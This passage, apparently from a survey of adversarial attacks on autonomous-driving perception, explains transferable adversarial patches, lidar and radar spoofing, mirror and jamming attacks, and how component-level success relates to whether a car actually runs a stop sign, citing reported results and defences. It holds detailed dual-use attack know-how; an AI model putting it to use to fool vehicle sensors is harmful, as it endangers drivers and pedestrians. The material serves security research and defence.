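An attack on a single surrogate can exploit quirks that no other model shares. One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once by minimising a weighted sum of their attack losses. The gradient components that the models share add up, while those specific to one model partly cancel. Varying the input helps for a similar reason, because a change that still works after rotation, cropping and colour shifts is less likely to depend on the details of one model.

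Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, combined the two methods. They optimised a patch on two detectors while randomly altering the images and blanking out parts of the patch. They measured the effect in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes. A plain grey patch of the same kind served as a control, since any patch hides part of the object. On MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, patches lowered the score of a detector that they hadn't used as a surrogate:

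| Surrogates | Unseen detector | mAP with grey patch | mAP with adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD | 56.89 | 32.08 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | YOLOv5 | 58.89 | 28.15 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | Faster R-CNN | 46.95 | 33.87 |

Adding SSD as a third surrogate lowered SSD's own score only from 32.08 to 30.65. YOLOv5 scored 33.09 against the patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD, so that patch did less damage to YOLOv5 than the patch optimised without it. In these tests, the combination of surrogates mattered more than whether the target was among them.

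SSD scored 37.47 and 40.06 against two earlier patches, both trained only on a small version of YOLOv5. This fits the idea that several surrogates are better than one, although the methods differed in other ways. Zhu and colleagues also adjusted the weight of each surrogate during training, but this hardly affected transfer to SSD, which scored 32.18 without the adjustment.

A fall in mAP can overstate how many objects the detector missed. A predicted box normally counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Cao and colleagues found that a patch can break one box around a pedestrian into several small ones, or shrink it to the upper body. mAP then falls sharply, but a car would still detect someone in the road and could brake. They therefore count an attack on an image as successful only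 if at least one pedestrian has no predicted box touching them. By this measure, their patch had a success rate of at most 52% on unseen detectors. The drops reported by Zhu and colleagues may also include many objects that the detectors still partly found.

The surrogate's data matters as well as its design. Cao and colleagues optimised their patch on a single surrogate with images about 600 pixels across, then tested it on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more. Earlier patches had worked poorly on such images because pedestrians take up a smaller part of them. The researchers padded the images so that people kept their absolute size, and reached a success rate of up to 54% on unseen datasets.

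### Why targeted attacks transfer less well

A targeted attack transfers only if the surrogate and the target both output the particular wrong label the attacker chose. A change to an image may make both models less likely to classify it as a stop sign, but lead them to different wrong labels.

Suppose the target gives "stop sign" a logit of 6.1, "speed limit" 4.0 and "yield" 3.9. The attacker finds a change that makes his surrogate output "speed limit". On the target, the same change lowers "stop sign" to 3.6, but raises "speed limit" only to 4.2 and "yield" to 4.4. The target now outputs "yield", so the attack has transferred if any error counts, but not if the attacker needed "speed limit". With dozens of sign types, there are many more ways to get an error other than the intended one.

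Using several surrogate models helps here too, because a change that makes all of them output "speed limit" is less likely to depend on one model's particular decision boundaries.

### Transfer between traffic-sign classifiers and between driving models

Ji and colleagues put patches around the edges of traffic signs, where drivers are less likely to notice them. They trained four classifiers on the same Chinese traffic-sign data: ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV3 and Gtsrb-CNN, a network designed for traffic signs. All four were at least 96.8% accurate on unaltered images. They then optimised patches on each network and tried them on the other three. Up to 74.0% of the patches transferred to some networks, but those optimised on the other three had little effect on Gtsrb-CNN.

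The 74.0% success rate covers only patches that had already fooled the network they were built on. White-box success reached 80% to 92%, depending on the network.

The researchers also printed patches built on Gtsrb-CNN and photographed them from up to 1.5 metres away. These fooled Gtsrb-CNN in 78.3% of cases and the other networks in 43.3% to 51.7%, so patches transferred from Gtsrb-CNN much better than to it. The researchers had chosen the patches that transferred best in the digital tests, so the printed results look stronger than those a typical patch would produce. The prints were also on A4 paper, much smaller than a real sign.

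In the transfer test in *Beyond Crash*, the attacker used patches on his car's rear screen to steer complete driving models along a route he chose. The researchers optimised the patches on one version of a driving model called TCP and used them on two others. All three process the camera image with a ResNet-34 network, but the targets had different internal sizes and output layers for driving. One target was an existing model, and the researchers had trained the other further on driving data.

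Each target drove four simulated routes. The existing model followed the attacker's route to the end every time, and the retrained one covered 79% to 100% of it. After the screen switched patches, the steering changed in the intended direction 73% to 100% of the time for the existing model and 71% to 76% for the retrained one. Random steering changes would go in the intended direction about half the time, so the patches influenced both models but were far from controlling them completely.

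The result is less surprising than it seems for a targeted attack, because the patches only had to push the steering in the right direction and the attacker could correct errors during the attack. The attacker's rear camera tracks the victim's position, and the system selects a stronger patch if the victim's car doesn't turn enough, which isn't possible with a single printed patch.

The studies used quite different degrees of similarity between surrogate and target:

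| Study | What the surrogate and target shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Crash* | The driving task, the model family and the type of image network | Internal sizes, output layers and weights |
| Ji and colleagues | The task and the training data | The network design |
| Zhu and colleagues | The detection task | The detector design |
| Cao and colleagues | The detection task | The detector design and, in some tests, the image resolution |

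The most similar pair of models gave the most consistent transfer, as expected from the gradient account. This is weak evidence because the studies measured success differently and only the attacker in *Beyond Crash* could adjust to the victim's response. None of the studies shows that a patch would work against a commercial car, whose models may resemble public surrogates less than the tested models did.

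### What a failed transfer can mean

An attack may fail to transfer because the target is robust, because the surrogate is too different from the target, or because the attack is too weak.

Patches that Ji and colleagues built on the other networks mostly failed against Gtsrb-CNN. When they optimised patches on Gtsrb-CNN itself, up to 84.09% succeeded, more than the 80.08% they reached against ResNet50. The transfer results alone could therefore have made Gtsrb-CNN look like the most robust of the four networks. They suggest that the patches transferred poorly because of the difference in architecture.

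A weak attack can fail on the target even with a good surrogate. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake gets an input just past the surrogate's decision boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly further from the original input x, the target still gives the right answer. Continuing until the surrogate is confidently wrong often helps, although too many steps can also overfit the attack to the surrogate.

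An evaluator can separate these explanations by first checking how strongly the attack fools the surrogate. If it works well there, the evaluator can attack the target directly, using the target's own gradients. A successful direct attack shows that the target isn't robust and suggests that the surrogate was the problem. An evaluator who doesn't have the target's weights can try surrogates with other designs and training data, but a failure still gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, possibly a very loose one.

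### A transfer attack with a conditional guarantee

Chistyakova and Pautov designed a method that, under certain assumptions, always finds an adversarial example for a black-box model. It combines transfer with queries by retraining the surrogate each time an attack fails. For each image x, the attacker

1. gets the target's labels for x and about 300 similar images, and trains a surrogate on them,
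2. uses gradients to find a point z₁ within distance r of x that fools the surrogate,
3. sends z₁ to the target and stops if it gives the same wrong label,
4. otherwise adds z₁ and the target's label to the training data, retrains the surrogate and searches again in a smaller region around z₁.

Each new search region has a radius of at most t times the distance between the last two points, where t is slightly below 1. The search also stays within distance r of x.

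The guarantee needs three assumptions. On every training image, the surrogate must give the same label as the target, and its top score must exceed the next highest by more than 2c, where c is a fixed positive constant. The surrogate's scores must change by at most γ per unit of distance. The attacker must be able to fool the surrogate in every round.

Suppose the target keeps giving the right label. After each failure, the new surrogate must also give that label at the last point tried, with a lead of more than 2c. To fool it again, the attacker has to overturn this lead within the new, smaller region. The top score can fall by at most γ times the distance moved, and a rival can rise by at most the same amount, so he has to move more than c/γ. But the distance available after n − 1 rounds is at most tⁿ⁻¹ · r. Once

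tⁿ⁻¹ · r ≤ c/γ,

he can't fool the surrogate any more, which contradicts the third assumption. The attack on the target must therefore have succeeded by then. With t = 0.99 and r = 0.125, as in the experiments, and illustrative values of c = 0.1 and γ = 10, this takes up to 252 rounds.

The guarantee depends heavily on the third assumption. If the target is robust within distance r of x, there is no adversarial example there for the method to find, so the three assumptions can't all hold. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply that every black-box model is vulnerable. A round in which the attacker can't fool the surrogate doesn't prove that the target is robust either, because the search may have missed an example. Chistyakova and Pautov consider the assumptions achievable with a suitable surrogate, but list relying less on the third as future work.

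The surrogate in the experiments was a ResNet-18, and the targets were a ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a Transformer-based image model. The attack used only the target's labels and succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs tested on each target, with about 490 queries per image. Several existing query attacks also succeeded every time, but this one made smaller changes to the images. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.153 for ResNet-50 and 0.165 for ViT-B, compared with 0.180 and 0.190 for GeoDA, the closest competitor.

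These changes are still large, about five times the common budget of 8/255. The averages also exceed the stated starting radius of 0.125, so at least some of the examples lie outside the region the guarantee covers for that radius.

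## Attacks that enter through the sensor

A transfer attack still needs a surrogate model. An attacker who forges the sensor's measurements may not need any model, because they only have to imitate what the sensor would record from a different scene.

### Controlling a signal instead of a file

An attacker who works through a sensor controls only the light, sound or radio waves that reach it, whereas one who edits an image file can set every pixel to an exact value. The sensor's electronics turn the incoming signal into data, so how much the attacker can control that data depends on how the sensor works.

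A lidar measures distance with the formula

d = c · Δt / 2,

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo after 100 nanoseconds gives a distance of 15 metres. A pulse from another laser that arrives at the same moment gives the same distance, whether or not anything is there.

The attacker's precision depends on timing, since an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a forged point by 1.5 metres. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) cites physical tests in which forged points were off by about 10 centimetres within a frame and 35 centimetres between frames. The Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar in the first two studies below, detects returns for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, so a forged point can't appear more than 100 metres away. The sensor also limits the direction of forged points, because a rotating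 lidar places each point in the direction it is facing at that moment. The attack in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) could forge points across only 8° of the horizontal view.

These limits take the place of the perturbation budget ε. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, write the 2019 attack as

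minimise L(x ⊕ Φ(T′); M) over all T′ in A.

Here T′ is a set of forged points, and A contains every set that the attacker's equipment can produce. Φ is the detector's preprocessing, x is the features of the real scene, and ⊕ merges them with the features of the forged points. The loss L is low when the detector M reports a vehicle that isn't there. With the equipment that Sun and colleagues used, A allowed up to 200 points within a 10° span of the horizontal view. This limited where the attacker could change the measurement, but the attacker could still fill an empty stretch of road with points, a large change by any ordinary measure of distance.

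### Knowing the sensor and knowing the model

Radar is the clearest example of a sensor that an attacker can understand well without knowing anything about the perception model that uses its data. Many car radars transmit a signal whose frequency rises at a steady rate S. When an echo returns after a delay τ, its frequency is S · τ lower than that of the signal being transmitted, and the radar computes the distance from this difference. If the frequency rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond, for example, a difference of 4 megahertz means a delay of 0.2 microseconds and a distance of 30 metres.

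To forge a clear echo, the attacker's signal must rise in frequency at the same rate as the radar's and start at the right time. Otherwise its energy spreads over many distances and looks like noise. White-box knowledge of the radar can therefore be enough to forge an echo without any knowledge of the model that interprets the radar's output, while an attacker who has all the model's weights may still be unable to produce the echo he needs. Varying the radar's waveform unpredictably makes forgery harder, even for an attacker who knows the radar, and requires no change to the model.

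Some attacks need very little knowledge of either. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors. A lidar pulse that hits a mirror can bounce on to another object and return the same way. The sensor assumes a straight path, so it records a distance of

d = d₁ + d₂,

where d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ the distance from the mirror to the object. If these are 10 and 6 metres, a false point appears 16 metres away in the direction of the mirror. A mirror can also hide an obstacle by sending pulses elsewhere. In road tests on an experimental vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, the false points led to emergency braking. The attacker needed only general knowledge of lidar and of the road. The light was the car's own, so a sensor that checks whether a pulse carries its own code would still accept it.

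A similar attack can target the car's estimate of its own position. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, assume an attacker who knows the car's route and the lidar's specifications but has no access to its software or data. Many systems track their position by aligning each scan with earlier ones, and a forged wall that moves from scan to scan can pull the alignment off course. The software ignores matching points that are more than a distance M apart, so a wall moving at speed v has to satisfy

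v · Δt ≤ M,

where Δt is the time between scans. With illustrative values of 0.1 seconds and 1 metre, the wall can move at up to 10 metres per second before the software starts ignoring it. The attacker uses knowledge of how such software generally works instead of the details of one program. In a physical test among buildings, this attack disrupted the position estimate, while two earlier ones had no effect. Small errors matter here, because an analysis that Nagata and colleagues cite puts the error that can take a car out of its lane at 0.29 metres on ordinary roads.

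### Optimising forged points against a known detector

Cao and colleagues wanted Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, to detect a nonexistent obstacle about 5 metres ahead of the car. They first tried forging points without using knowledge of the detector. They varied the angle and shape of the pattern, and also tried a wall, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. They suspected that the 8° pattern was too narrow, since a car 1.8 metres wide fills about 20° of the view at that distance.

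They then assumed white-box access to the detector and the steps before and after it. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight features for each, such as the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. A later step keeps cells with estimates above 0.5, joins them into clusters and discards clusters with low average confidence.

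The attack needed a loss that reflected these later rules and a mathematical model of how the equipment could move a group of forged points. Gradient-based optimisation alone succeeded in only 30% of cases because it often got stuck at a local optimum. Adding wide sampling across the possible positions raised the success rate to about 75%, for the same reason that random starting points help PGD.

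These component-level rates are for modelled points, so they don't measure how often a roadside laser would succeed. For two scenarios, the researchers also ran Apollo's simulator on recorded driving data. The forged obstacle made a moving car brake hard, and it kept a car waiting at a red light from setting off again.

### A weakness that several detectors shared

Sun and colleagues tested whether the optimised points would transfer to detectors of different design. They built 20 sets that fooled Apollo 5.0, a later version of the same system, and tried them on PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and PointRCNN, which works on the points directly. None of the 20 fooled either detector. With so few attempts, the true transfer rate could still be as high as about 14%, but the attack depended on details of Apollo.

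However, the 2019 attack suggested a more general weakness, because it needed only 60 points to fake a vehicle a few metres ahead, where a real one would produce about 2,000. A real vehicle can appear with very few points if another vehicle in front of it blocks most of the laser pulses. Sun and colleagues found that none of the three detectors checked whether anything was blocking the view, so a sparse pattern that would make sense behind a truck also registered as a car on an empty road.

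This let them design an attack without using any detection model. They took a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, calculated which points a lidar would record if something hid most of it, and placed those points 5 to 8 metres in front of the victim. They tried this on about 15,000 recorded point clouds from KITTI, a public driving dataset. With 60 points, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time on average against each of the three detectors. The failed transfers were therefore weak evidence that PointPillars and PointRCNN were robust.

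Their defence also supports this explanation. CARLO, a check that runs after the detector, looks for laser pulses that passed straight through the space a reported vehicle should occupy. It cut the average attack success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector that makes more use of the view from the sensor, which shows which objects block others, cut it to 2.3%. Sun and colleagues report that both also held up against attacks designed with the defence in mind. But these checks only examine vehicles that the detector has reported, so, as You and colleagues point out, they cannot detect an attack that hides a real vehicle.

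### Newer sensors and moving vehicles

Both studies relied on a lidar that fires its pulses in a fixed order, so attackers could predict when each pulse would leave and time their own pulses to match. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato and colleagues (2024) tested newer sensors that vary this timing at random or give each pulse a recognisable pattern. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), their results show that these features make it much harder to inject a chosen shape.

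Random timing protects less well against attacks that hide a car than against those that create a convincing fake one, because only the latter need to be synchronised with the lidar. In the high-frequency attack that Sato and colleagues introduced, the laser fires far more often than the lidar does, so at least one false pulse can arrive during almost every listening period, regardless of when it begins. The real object's points then disappear among random ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the result as close to noise and notes that existing countermeasures don't reliably prevent missed pedestrians.

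A second study by Sato and colleagues (2025), *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, tested spoofing on vehicles at higher speeds and longer distances. The revised attack fires only while the lidar is scanning the target. According to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), it removed all the points in a sector 20° wide, but only 90% in sectors of 50° or 60°. It also needs loose synchronisation, so it fails for a whole scan if the attacker's receiver misses the lidar's pulse, and the chance of this varies with distance. The attack also removed a smaller share of points at higher speeds, according to You and colleagues. A removal rate measured at one speed or distance therefore can't be assumed to hold at others.

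These limits make it useful to know which points matter most to the detector. You et al. used gradients, averaged over many scenes, to map which parts of a car or pedestrian contribute most to a detection. They then simulated removing points only from the most important directions, in slices 1° wide. With three slices at the removal rates for 50 km/h, the 2025 attack hid 67% of pedestrians when aimed at their centre and 93% when aimed using the map.

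The map doesn't have to come from the target model. One made from PointPillars hid 95% of cars from another detector, SECOND, with 30 slices, while SECOND's own map hid 88%. The PointPillars result better fits the attacker described by You et al., who has no access to the target's weights. The attack could hide cars without knowledge of any model, but knowledge of one made it more efficient.

### Nine detectors under injection and removal

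Zhang and colleagues used ATLAS, a benchmark released in 2026, to test both kinds of attack on newer detectors. The attacker needs only the lidar's scan pattern, which is public, and knows nothing about the detector. The benchmark contains over 460,000 point clouds, made by applying twelve versions of the attacks to 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. At ten scans per second, those drives contain about 39,000 different moments, so most of the point clouds are variations on the same scenes.

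To inject phantom vehicles, the researchers placed lidar points recorded from real vehicles 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. They simulated the path of each pulse, so a forged point hid whatever was behind it and disappeared if a real object stood in front. Each phantom had between 100 and 1,000 points. It either kept its position relative to the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside, or stayed at a fixed place on the road. To simulate removal attacks, they deleted points from a sector around a real vehicle at the rates from Sato and colleagues (2025). The attacks ran for 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds, then stopped for 32.

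The clean score in the table is the detection score (mAP) without an attack. The injection column covers phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road, and the removal column covers a sector 60° wide.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
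| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors that score higher on clean data resist removal attacks better but are more vulnerable to injection attacks. When they ranked the nine detectors by resistance to each attack, the two rankings were nearly opposite (R² = 0.87). This R² does not measure how either kind of resistance relates to clean performance.

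The number of scans separates the detectors in this table even better than the clean score does. The five that use one scan had injection rates of 32% to 37% and removal rates of 68% to 77%. The four that combine several scans had injection rates of 45% to 54% and removal rates of 50% to 59%. DSVT is among the strongest on clean data, but its results under attack resemble those of the other single-scan detectors. The benchmark includes CenterPoint with one scan and with four, and the extra scans raised injection success by 13 points and lowered removal success by 18. MSF and PTT also use the four-scan CenterPoint as their first stage, so they may share its weakness.

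The clean score does seem to matter when the phantom moves with the car. In that setting, phantoms of the same size fooled DSVT in 28% of cases and CenterPoint in 10%, although both use a single scan. With nine detectors, the benchmark can't fully separate the effect of the clean score from that of the number of scans.

A detector's resistance to removal attacks also depends on some points surviving. With a 20° sector, where the attack removes every point, success rates were between 94% and 100% for all nine detectors. CenterPoint-4f, which uses four scans, evidently relied much more on the newest scan than on earlier ones, so the earlier scans gave little protection. When all four contained a 40° removal attack, it missed about 90% of the targets. After one clean scan, it missed about 15%, even though the other three scans were still corrupted.

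The benchmark counted a detection only if the reported box had an overlap of at least 0.7 with the true one. The injection rates may understate the danger, because a phantom with a poorly placed box didn't count as a successful injection even though a car might brake for it. The removal rates may overstate the danger, since a poorly placed box around a real vehicle counted as a successful removal.

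These attacks barely change average scores. The mAP of MSF-8f fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 under the injection attack that succeeded 54% of the time, because one false vehicle makes little difference among all the correct detections. A confidence threshold could not easily filter out the false detections either, because for most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of them had scores above 0.7.

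Zhang and colleagues blame the injection result on a common training practice called ground-truth sampling. Developers copy the points of labelled vehicles from one scene and paste them into others to give the detector more examples. The pasted vehicles often break the rules of visibility, for instance by appearing complete behind a wall. The detector is still trained to report them as real, so it learns to report injected vehicles too. This would also help explain why the detectors Sun and colleagues tested ignored objects blocking the view.

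The evidence for this cause is indirect. *ATLAS* also considers a second explanation, that detectors with memory carry an early error forward. To separate the two, the researchers gave PHiM a module that predicts which areas should be occupied and filters the input before detection. The module made removal slightly less successful but raised injection success in five of six settings, and by about 2 points on average across all six. *ATLAS* argues that errors couldn't have built up over time in this set-up, which leaves the training practice as the explanation. But the module also raised the clean score from 49.0 to 54.3, so the result may only repeat the original pattern. *ATLAS* doesn't include the more direct test of training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles.

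The attacks in the benchmark are also simulated, and Zhang and colleagues list tests with real spoofing equipment as future work. The success rates are well below the 80% that Sun and colleagues reported, but the phantoms were further away, and the detectors and definition of success were different. The lower rates therefore do not show that detectors have become more robust since 2020.

### Blur, interference and ghost objects in complete driving models

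*AD²* studies cameras instead of lidar, and complete driving models instead of detectors. It assumes an attacker who can neither query the model nor see its weights. The first attack imitates the blur that results when sound waves act on a camera's image stabiliser. The second adds the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference can cause. The third is a digital attack that adds ghost objects to the image while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, so it is closer to the attacks in earlier sections than to a sensor attack.

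The researchers ran two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with heavy traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score is

DS = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation, for example by a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits two vehicles and a pedestrian but completes the route scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives the scores when the attack affected every camera frame, every fourth or every eleventh, with the highest severity of interference and a budget of 8 for the ghost objects:

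| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interference | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |
| Ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |

Blur did the most consistent damage. With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran 3 red lights before it got stuck. Even blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, cut its score to 36. The car's other sensors, including lidar, worked normally throughout.

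The interference results are much less regular. Attacking every frame left Transfuser stuck after about 3 metres, but attacking every fourth frame had no effect on its score, and attacking every eleventh cut the score to 21.6. *AD²* suggests that the effect depends on whether the strips cover something important. Interfuser scored better under some attacks than without one, because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The study reports one result per setting on a single route, so differences of 20 or 30 points may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the near-total failures under continuous blur, because they occurred in both models.

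### Why a model that resists small changes can still accept forged evidence

Blur and interference destroy information, which can make any model drive worse. Injection works differently, because it supplies evidence for something false. Let g(s, a) be the measurement a sensor produces from a scene s when the attacker sends a signal a. Suppose he can make an empty road look exactly like a road with a car on it:

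g(empty road, a) = g(road with car, no signal).

When a phantom car produces the same measurement as a real one, a detector that receives only that measurement must give the same output for both. If it correctly reports the real car, it also reports the phantom. The attacker doesn't need the detector's weights, its scores or a surrogate model, because the attack relies on the detector working correctly.

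Robustness to small perturbations doesn't protect against injected vehicles, because it guarantees the right output only within a distance ε of a natural input. A point cloud with a forged car in it may be far outside that distance from the original scan of an empty road, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It may also be very close to a genuine scan of a car, in which case the guarantee would keep the detector reporting a car even if the forged points changed slightly. *ATLAS* didn't test detectors trained on adversarial examples, so how they would respond to injected vehicles remains an open question.

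Real forgeries are rarely perfect, so defenders can look for flaws. The 60 points that fooled three detectors were far too few for a car at that distance, and CARLO could catch them because laser pulses had passed through the space where the car should have been. The phantoms in ATLAS had more points and blocked the view behind them, so the same check would find fewer signs of forgery. As forgeries improve, defenders must rely more on information the attacker didn't control, such as data from another sensor or from a moment earlier.

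## Attacks on one component and attacks on the whole pipeline

Before a car brakes or steers, its driving system combines data from several camera frames and often several sensors. An attack can therefore fool the detector in most frames without changing the car's behavior, though a few errors at the right moment can be enough to change it.

### Counting frames and counting drives

For an attack that hides a stop sign, the component-level success rate is

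C = frames in which the detector misses the sign / all frames recorded,

and the system-level success rate is

S = drives in which the car crosses the stop line / all drives.

Neither rate determines the other. Suppose a camera records 100 frames as a car approaches a stop sign. If the attack hides the sign in the first 80 frames, but the detector finds it in the last 20 while the car still has enough room to brake, C is 80% and the car still stops. An attacker who wants the car to brake for a sign that doesn't exist may need only 5 false detections in 100 frames. C is then 5%, but S could be 100%.

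### Stop-sign attacks that never made the car run the sign

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured both rates for the same attacks. They tested three published methods of hiding a stop sign with a printed pattern (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four detectors. None of the methods had public code, so they rebuilt two of them and used sign images supplied by the developers of the third.

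They printed full-size signs and filmed them at the roadside while approaching from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine distance bands and measured how often the detector found the sign in each.

The driving took place in a simulator. The researchers generated detections from the simulated sign's true position, then randomly deleted some at the rate they had measured for the car's distance from the sign. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

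| Attack | Detector | Component-level success | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The highest component-level rate is less impressive than it looks. It is an average over the nine bands, and YOLOv2 couldn't find even a clean sign in most of them:

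| Distance | Clean sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

By the same measure, a clean sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the attack added less than 5 points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. A component-level rate is hard to interpret without the miss rate for an unaltered object at the same distances.

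### Braking distance and tracking

The car only has to find the sign while it still has room to stop. At speed v and with a braking deceleration a, it needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a.

With hard braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to keep the sign hidden until the car is within this distance. An attack that works only within this distance comes too late, because the detector will already have found the sign in time for the car to stop.

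The tracker makes the attack harder. In Apollo, it starts a track after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. At 30 mph, the last useful distance band is 15 to 20 metres, where YOLOv3 found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six frames is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

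Even a much stronger attack can fail at this stage. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance of six misses in a row is 53%, but the chance of 40 in a row is only 1.5%. The study also tested a tracker with R = 40, which at 20 frames per second keeps a sign for two seconds after the last detection. A car at 35 mph travels 31 metres in that time.

The simulation may have made tracks too hard to break, because it deleted each detection independently. On a real road, the light and viewing angle barely change from one frame to the next, so misses probably come in runs. With a miss rate of 60%, the chance of six misses in a row is 4.7% if the misses are independent, but close to 60% if they all come in long runs.

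### Designing the attack around the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how the attacks choose their training images. Attackers usually paste the sign into images at many sizes, so that the pattern works at different distances, and they use every size equally often. A real drive produces a different mix. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = f · L / D,

where f is the camera's focal length. If the car moves at a constant speed v and the camera records η frames per second, the number of frames with a width close to s is proportional to

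η · f · L / (v · s²).

A width of about 20 pixels therefore occurs four times as often as one of about 40. The first change was to use sizes in these proportions.

The second change was to train the attack only on distances that can affect whether the car stops. These lie between the car's braking distance and the distance at which the detector starts to find a clean sign.

The researchers compared the versions only where the car always stopped for a clean sign, which left six combinations of detector and speed. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line:

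| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes | Critical distances | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

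With both changes, the average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70%. The component-level rate rose much less. For FTE on YOLOv5, it rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while the average violation rate rose from 0% to 63%.

Slower cars were harder to attack. At 25 mph, the car can wait to brake until it is about 10 metres from the stop line, and printed patterns tend to work badly at close range. Between 10 and 15 metres, the redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 4.3% of frames, and the car never crossed the line. The 10% in the table is one run out of ten, and came only after the researchers added a loss term that favours smoother patterns.

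The original attacks' zero violation rates also depend on how hard the car brakes. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentler braking lengthens the braking distance from 20 to 36 metres, and beyond 30 metres this attack hid the sign in at least 96% of frames. However, between 35 and 40 metres, YOLOv5 found a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. The comparison includes no violation rate for clean signs under gentle braking, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

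A published T-shirt pattern that attacks pedestrian detection led to collisions without any redesign, in 47% of simulated runs on average across three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned version raised this to 82%. So the finding that component-level attacks have no effect on the system holds for these stop-sign attacks under hard braking, but not for every object.

All the attacks were white-box, and none was tested with a real car driving towards a sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues leave black-box attacks and tests on commercial cars to future work.

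### The same attacks on four commercial cars

Some of the same researchers tested RP2, SIB and FTE on cars sold in the United States. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands. These cars recognise signs with a front camera and display them to the driver. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they built each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN and relied on transfer to the cars.

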